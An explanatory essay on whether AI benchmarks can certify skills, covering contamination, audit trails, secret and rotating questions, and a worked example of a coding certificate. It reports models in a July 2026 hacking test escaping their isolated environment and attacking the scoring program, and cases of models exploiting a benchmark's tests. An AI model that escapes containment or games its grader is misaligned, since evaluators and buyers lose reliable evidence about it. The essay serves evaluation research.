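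The highest score on the index rose by five points in November, but none of the six models that Hong then tested met the standard for employees. The models' work may still have improved, since a model could go from meeting 65 percent of the requirements to meeting 90 percent and get the same verdict. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will always make models look unready.

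### Problems with no answer key

Unlike the answers to ordinary test items, the answers to unsolved problems in mathematics can't leak before someone finds and publishes them. Solving these problems is also real work, since mathematicians already wanted the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

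It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both have one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column, which gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms for a 20-by-20 table. For the determinant, the minus signs allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs must eventually exceed every fixed power of the table's size.

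Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist yet. It may have practiced on a great deal of other mathematics, but a problem that experts couldn't solve for more than 40 years differs far more from exercises with known answers than GSM1k does from GSM8K. These results are the strongest evidence so far that skill from training can carry over to new problems, at least within mathematics. They also make it hard to believe that the near-perfect scores on school and contest mathematics came mostly from memory.

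Announced solutions to open problems are weak evidence of how reliable the models are. Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom say how many they tried. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each open problem. If its developer tries 300 of them, the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent. An outsider who sees only one proof can't tell whether the model solves 1 percent of the problems it attempts or half of them.

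OpenAI's protein design results are more informative here. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 lab-tested proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. Someone planning to use the model can use this success rate of about 11 percent to work out how many designs to pay for. The rate would be lower if it included any designs the company discarded before lab testing.

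It is unusually easy to find out whether a proof is right. A developer can generate thousands of attempts, use Lean to reject the bad ones and keep the one that works, so even a tiny success rate can be useful. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its proof about Yang–Mills theory, a famous problem in mathematical physics, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Reading the formal statement still takes far less time than checking every step of a proof that long.

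Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. If a model drafts a sound contract one time in 100 and a lawyer needs an hour to check each draft, getting a usable contract takes about 100 hours of the lawyer's time. The firm would do better to have the lawyer write it.

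## What would a benchmark need in order to certify a skill?

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A compass guides research by identifying the better model, which is all a developer needs when comparing training data. A certificate shows that a model is good enough for a particular use, such as calculating doses in a hospital.

Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, holds certificates to a stricter standard because other people bear the consequences of mistakes. A developer that misreads a score wastes a training run, but a hospital that misreads one harms patients who had no say in the test. Regulators are in the hardest position because they often have to rely on public evidence beforehand or step in after the harm, whereas a company can try a model before committing to it. Developers will also train for whatever threshold regulators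 set. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists several places where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

A benchmark can guide research well even if it is bad at certifying skills, which may be why its critics and defenders often argue about different things. Raji and colleagues criticize benchmarks as certificates of general ability. Researchers who reply that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress are defending their use as a guide for research.

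### Why faulty benchmarks still helped

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks as a guide for research. Hardt accepts almost all of the critics' points, including that benchmarks invite gaming, narrow what researchers work on and favor big companies, but argues that the field has advanced mainly by competing on them. More than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, and researchers often scaled up the designs that did well there to ImageNet. This worked, though it looks reckless, because the rankings carried over. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper shared as the first for benchmark-driven research.

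Hardt admits that this success is more an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet, and faster chips and larger datasets would have brought some progress anyway. The rankings also held up among models trained on the same data, whereas today's language models are trained on different data. Koyejo is similarly cautious about the ImageNet replication, which showed that rankings can survive a new test but not that they always will. Quanta Magazine sums up Hardt's view of today's benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

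### Five requirements

Even a perfect compass wouldn't tell the hospital whether the best model is safe to use. For that, a certificate should meet at least these requirements:

- It makes a claim that could turn out to be false, about what the model can do, on which tasks, with which tools and in how many attempts.
- Evidence connects the score to the claim. The test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks in the claim, and a passing answer is one that somebody could use.
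- Developers can't raise the score without also raising the skill in the claim.
- The tester knows roughly how far off the result could be, both from chance and from faults in the test.
- The tester has nothing to gain from a pass or a failure.

A certificate like this doesn't depend on the cost condition, because it is based on a direct test of the skill rather than an inference from something else. Koyejo notes that certificates exist in narrow, regulated fields such as medical devices and aviation. Nobody has yet built a general one for models that people can ask to do almost anything.

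### How many benchmarks come close?

For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. These are some of their results:

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
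| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

So at most 16 percent, or about 71 benchmarks, had both evidence of validity and an estimate of error. The number that could certify a skill must be lower, because the reviewers accepted modest evidence, such as makers suggesting that their design better captured what users want. The percentages are somewhat imprecise, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out most benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

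How a benchmark samples problems can determine what its scores mean. Students take the AIME mathematics contest without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large, awkward numbers. The reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school math, and object mainly when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

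To certify a skill, a benchmark also needs evidence that it measures that skill and not something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. If those labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Some similarity between reasoning and knowledge rankings is expected, because the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters and larger models tend to do better at both.

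Model size is a less convincing explanation for the results on BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. A company could train a model to reason better, see its BBQ score rise and announce that the model had become less biased.

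Test reports often omit the conditions as well. *Benchmark Contamination*, a taxonomy by Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), includes an audit of 41 documents from AI developers and researchers. Only 13 percent reported the elicitation budget, or how much effort went into getting good answers from the model. The people who coded the documents often disagreed, so this figure is rough too.

### What each remedy removes

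There are four common proposals for making scores more trustworthy. Each removes a different part of the score:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Most memory of the questions | Practice and faults | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Regularly replaced questions | Memory of old questions | Practice at the same type of question | Expert labor, and harder comparisons over time |
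| Published audit trails | Faults and visible cheating | Practice and hidden memory | Reviewers' time |
| Separate tests for reward and measurement | Much of the incentive to prepare for the measuring test | Practice that developers do for other reasons | A second test whose results can't affect sales |

None of these methods reliably removes the effect of practice. Giving every model the same practice before the test evens out the effect, but the results then apply to the retrained models, not the ones on sale.

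### Secret questions

*Benchmark Contamination* describes several ways answers can reach a model even if nobody leaks the questions. The model may have trained on the sources behind the questions, such as the published case reports used to build one private genetics test. It may have trained on later news, so a question about which gene will turn out to cause a disease tests only recall. It may have seen so many questions of one pattern that it hardly needs to reason about a new one. Or it may find the answer during the test, for example in a project's version history or on the web.

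Cutting off the internet should prevent some of this, but it can fail with a capable enough model. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the attack had targeted the scoring program.

A hidden test also becomes less secret with use. Lin, Campos and colleagues, who designed the leaderboards for the search benchmark MS MARCO, point out in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (2022) that every submission leaks information about the hidden test. If a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, someone who knows none of the answers could submit 100 sheets of random guesses, then reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 500. Together, the sheets would now have slightly more right answers than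 wrong ones, and a final sheet with the majority answer to each question would score about 60 percent. With 400 sheets, it would score about 69 percent, but the guesser would still get only about 50 percent on new questions.

Kaggle's entrants gained little from repeated testing, so this is a worst case. It is still a good reason to limit submissions, since the same trick with five sheets scores only about 52 percent.

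The questions can also leak when testers send them to a developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. In principle, such an environment can run a model on a test without showing the developer the questions or the tester the model. That would protect the questions but wouldn't make them more representative of real work.

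### Regularly replaced questions

A model can't have memorized questions written after it was trained. But writing good questions gets more expensive as models improve, and Esposito and Zhang argue that private test makers will write too few because they pay the whole cost of each question but receive only part of its value.

Suppose a new question is worth a total of $5,000 to the people who rely on the benchmark, and the maker can collect a fifth of that. The maker will stop adding questions once they cost more than $1,000 each, although questions costing up to $5,000 would be worth having. Esposito and Zhang want governments to cover the difference. Esposito has a stake in this, but the argument is a standard one about public goods.

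Progress on a benchmark can stall after a few rounds if new questions are chosen because current models get them wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summary of work by Hardt's group, reports a proof of this. The proof doesn't show how often stalling happens.

### One test for rewards, another for measurement

Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. Schools have the same problem, as the economist Derek Neal explained in a 2011 talk, *Two for the Price of One?* To find out whether students know more than they did last year, testers have to repeat some questions and keep the same format. That makes the test predictable, and if teachers' pay depends on the results, coaching students for it becomes their best strategy.

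Neal proposes two tests. The one that determines rewards should have new questions and a new format each time. Barlevy and Neal show that this is practical if rewards depend only on rank, because then nobody has to work out whether this year's test was harder. The other test can repeat questions and be used to track progress. Neal argues in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* (2011) that its results are more reliable because teachers gain nothing by distorting them.

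An AI version could be a yearly contest on unfamiliar tasks, with publicity or contracts for the winners, alongside a quiet test that measures progress. Keeping the second test quiet would be the hard part. If the organizers published its scores for named models, buyers would use them and developers would start preparing for the test, so they might have to publish only an average for the leading models. That would help a government follow progress, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose a model. The contest wouldn't help the hospital much either, since the winning model might still not be good enough for the hospital's needs.

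### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would include how people checked the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and how models score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI didn't meet this standard when it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

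Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

Audits can give a buyer some idea of how far to trust a pass. *CodeAssay* (2026), a coding benchmark, audited 135 of its tasks and increased the number of checks from 814 to 1,242. It also measured how often the checks miss bugs by making 4,008 small changes to programs, of the kind that usually introduce a bug. The hidden tests that determine the score caught 2,999, or 75 percent. Some of the other changes may have been harmless, but a buyer now knows that a program can pass CodeAssay and still contain a bug.

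An audit can also show that cheating had little effect on scores. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reviewed all 2,912 attempts on its leaderboard, 208 for each of 14 models, and set eight scores to zero because the models had exploited the test or broken its rules. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The paper also warns that seeing no attempts to cheat doesn't prove that there were none. If a model remembers an answer, a reviewer may see no sign of that.

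### Public procedures, private questions

A complete audit trail could give away the questions. Esposito and Zhang would therefore publish the procedures and protect the questions still in use. Anyone could find out who governs the benchmark, who writes the questions, how the makers check for contamination and when they retire old questions. Esposito and Zhang describe the effect with an equation:

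next year's validity = (1 − share lost) × this year's validity + renewal.

If a benchmark loses a constant share of its validity each year and new questions restore a constant amount, its validity settles at the amount restored divided by the share lost. Suppose new questions restore 0.2 a year. If the questions are private and the benchmark loses 20 percent of its validity each year, validity settles at 0.2/0.2, or 1. If publishing the questions raises the loss to 50 percent, it settles at 0.4. If the questions are private but secretive management halves the amount restored to 0.1, it settles at 0.5.

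These numbers are invented, and the conclusion mostly follows from the model's assumptions that public questions wear out faster and that open procedures lead to better new ones. The model also leaves out the advantage that outsiders can find faults in public questions. The LessWrong post that criticized SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did was possible only because the tasks were public. Benchmark developers could keep some of this advantage by showing live questions to independent reviewers and publishing each question, with the reviewers' verdict, once it is retired.

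Independence matters more when the questions are private. Without changing any scores, a developer with influence over the test can encourage the makers to include more of the tasks its models are good at, and nobody outside would notice.

### Rewriting "85 percent"

The statement "the model scores 85 percent on a coding test" leaves out which code was involved, how many attempts the model had and whether anyone would use the results. Here is how an independent tester might turn it into a claim that a certificate could support.

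The tester randomly selects 400 bugs that users reported to 40 open-source Python projects after the model's training ended. The model gets one attempt at each, without internet access, and 340 of its patches, or 85 percent, pass the projects' tests. Maintainers then review a random 100 of the passing patches without knowing who wrote them, and accept 60.

The model's estimated success rate is therefore 0.85 × 0.60, or 51 percent. The standard error is about 1.8 points for the pass rate and 4.9 points for the acceptance rate, which gives a combined standard error of

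√((0.85 × 4.9)² + (0.60 × 1.8)²) = 4.3 points.

A 95 percent interval runs from about 43 to 59 percent. The certificate could then read: "Version 3.1, using the published settings and one attempt, produces a patch that maintainers would accept for 43 to 59 percent of new bugs in open-source Python projects." Each part of that claim needs its own evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs |
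|---|---|
| Version 3.1, published settings, one attempt | A record of the exact model, software and spending limit, and proof that buyers get the same version |
| Maintainers would accept | Blind reviews, with some human patches mixed in to show how strict the maintainers are |
| 43 to 59 percent | The sample sizes, the calculation and an audit of the tests |
| New bugs | Dates for every bug, and logs showing that the model didn't find the fix during the test |
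| Open-source Python projects | A random sample from a published list, not just the projects that are easiest to set up |

The interval should probably be wider, because bugs from the same project tend to be alike, so 400 of them provide less information than 400 unrelated ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 reviews. Using another model as a reviewer would be cheaper, but Hardt warns that this saves less than it seems to. If the model under test is at least as good as the reviewing model, even the best correction for the reviewing model's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human reviews would. The tester would still need about 50 human reviews for the same precision.

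Practice isn't a problem here, because it improves exactly the skill being certified. To certify software engineering in general, the tester would also have to show that the model does well on work that looks nothing like fixing a reported bug, such as designing a program from a vague request.
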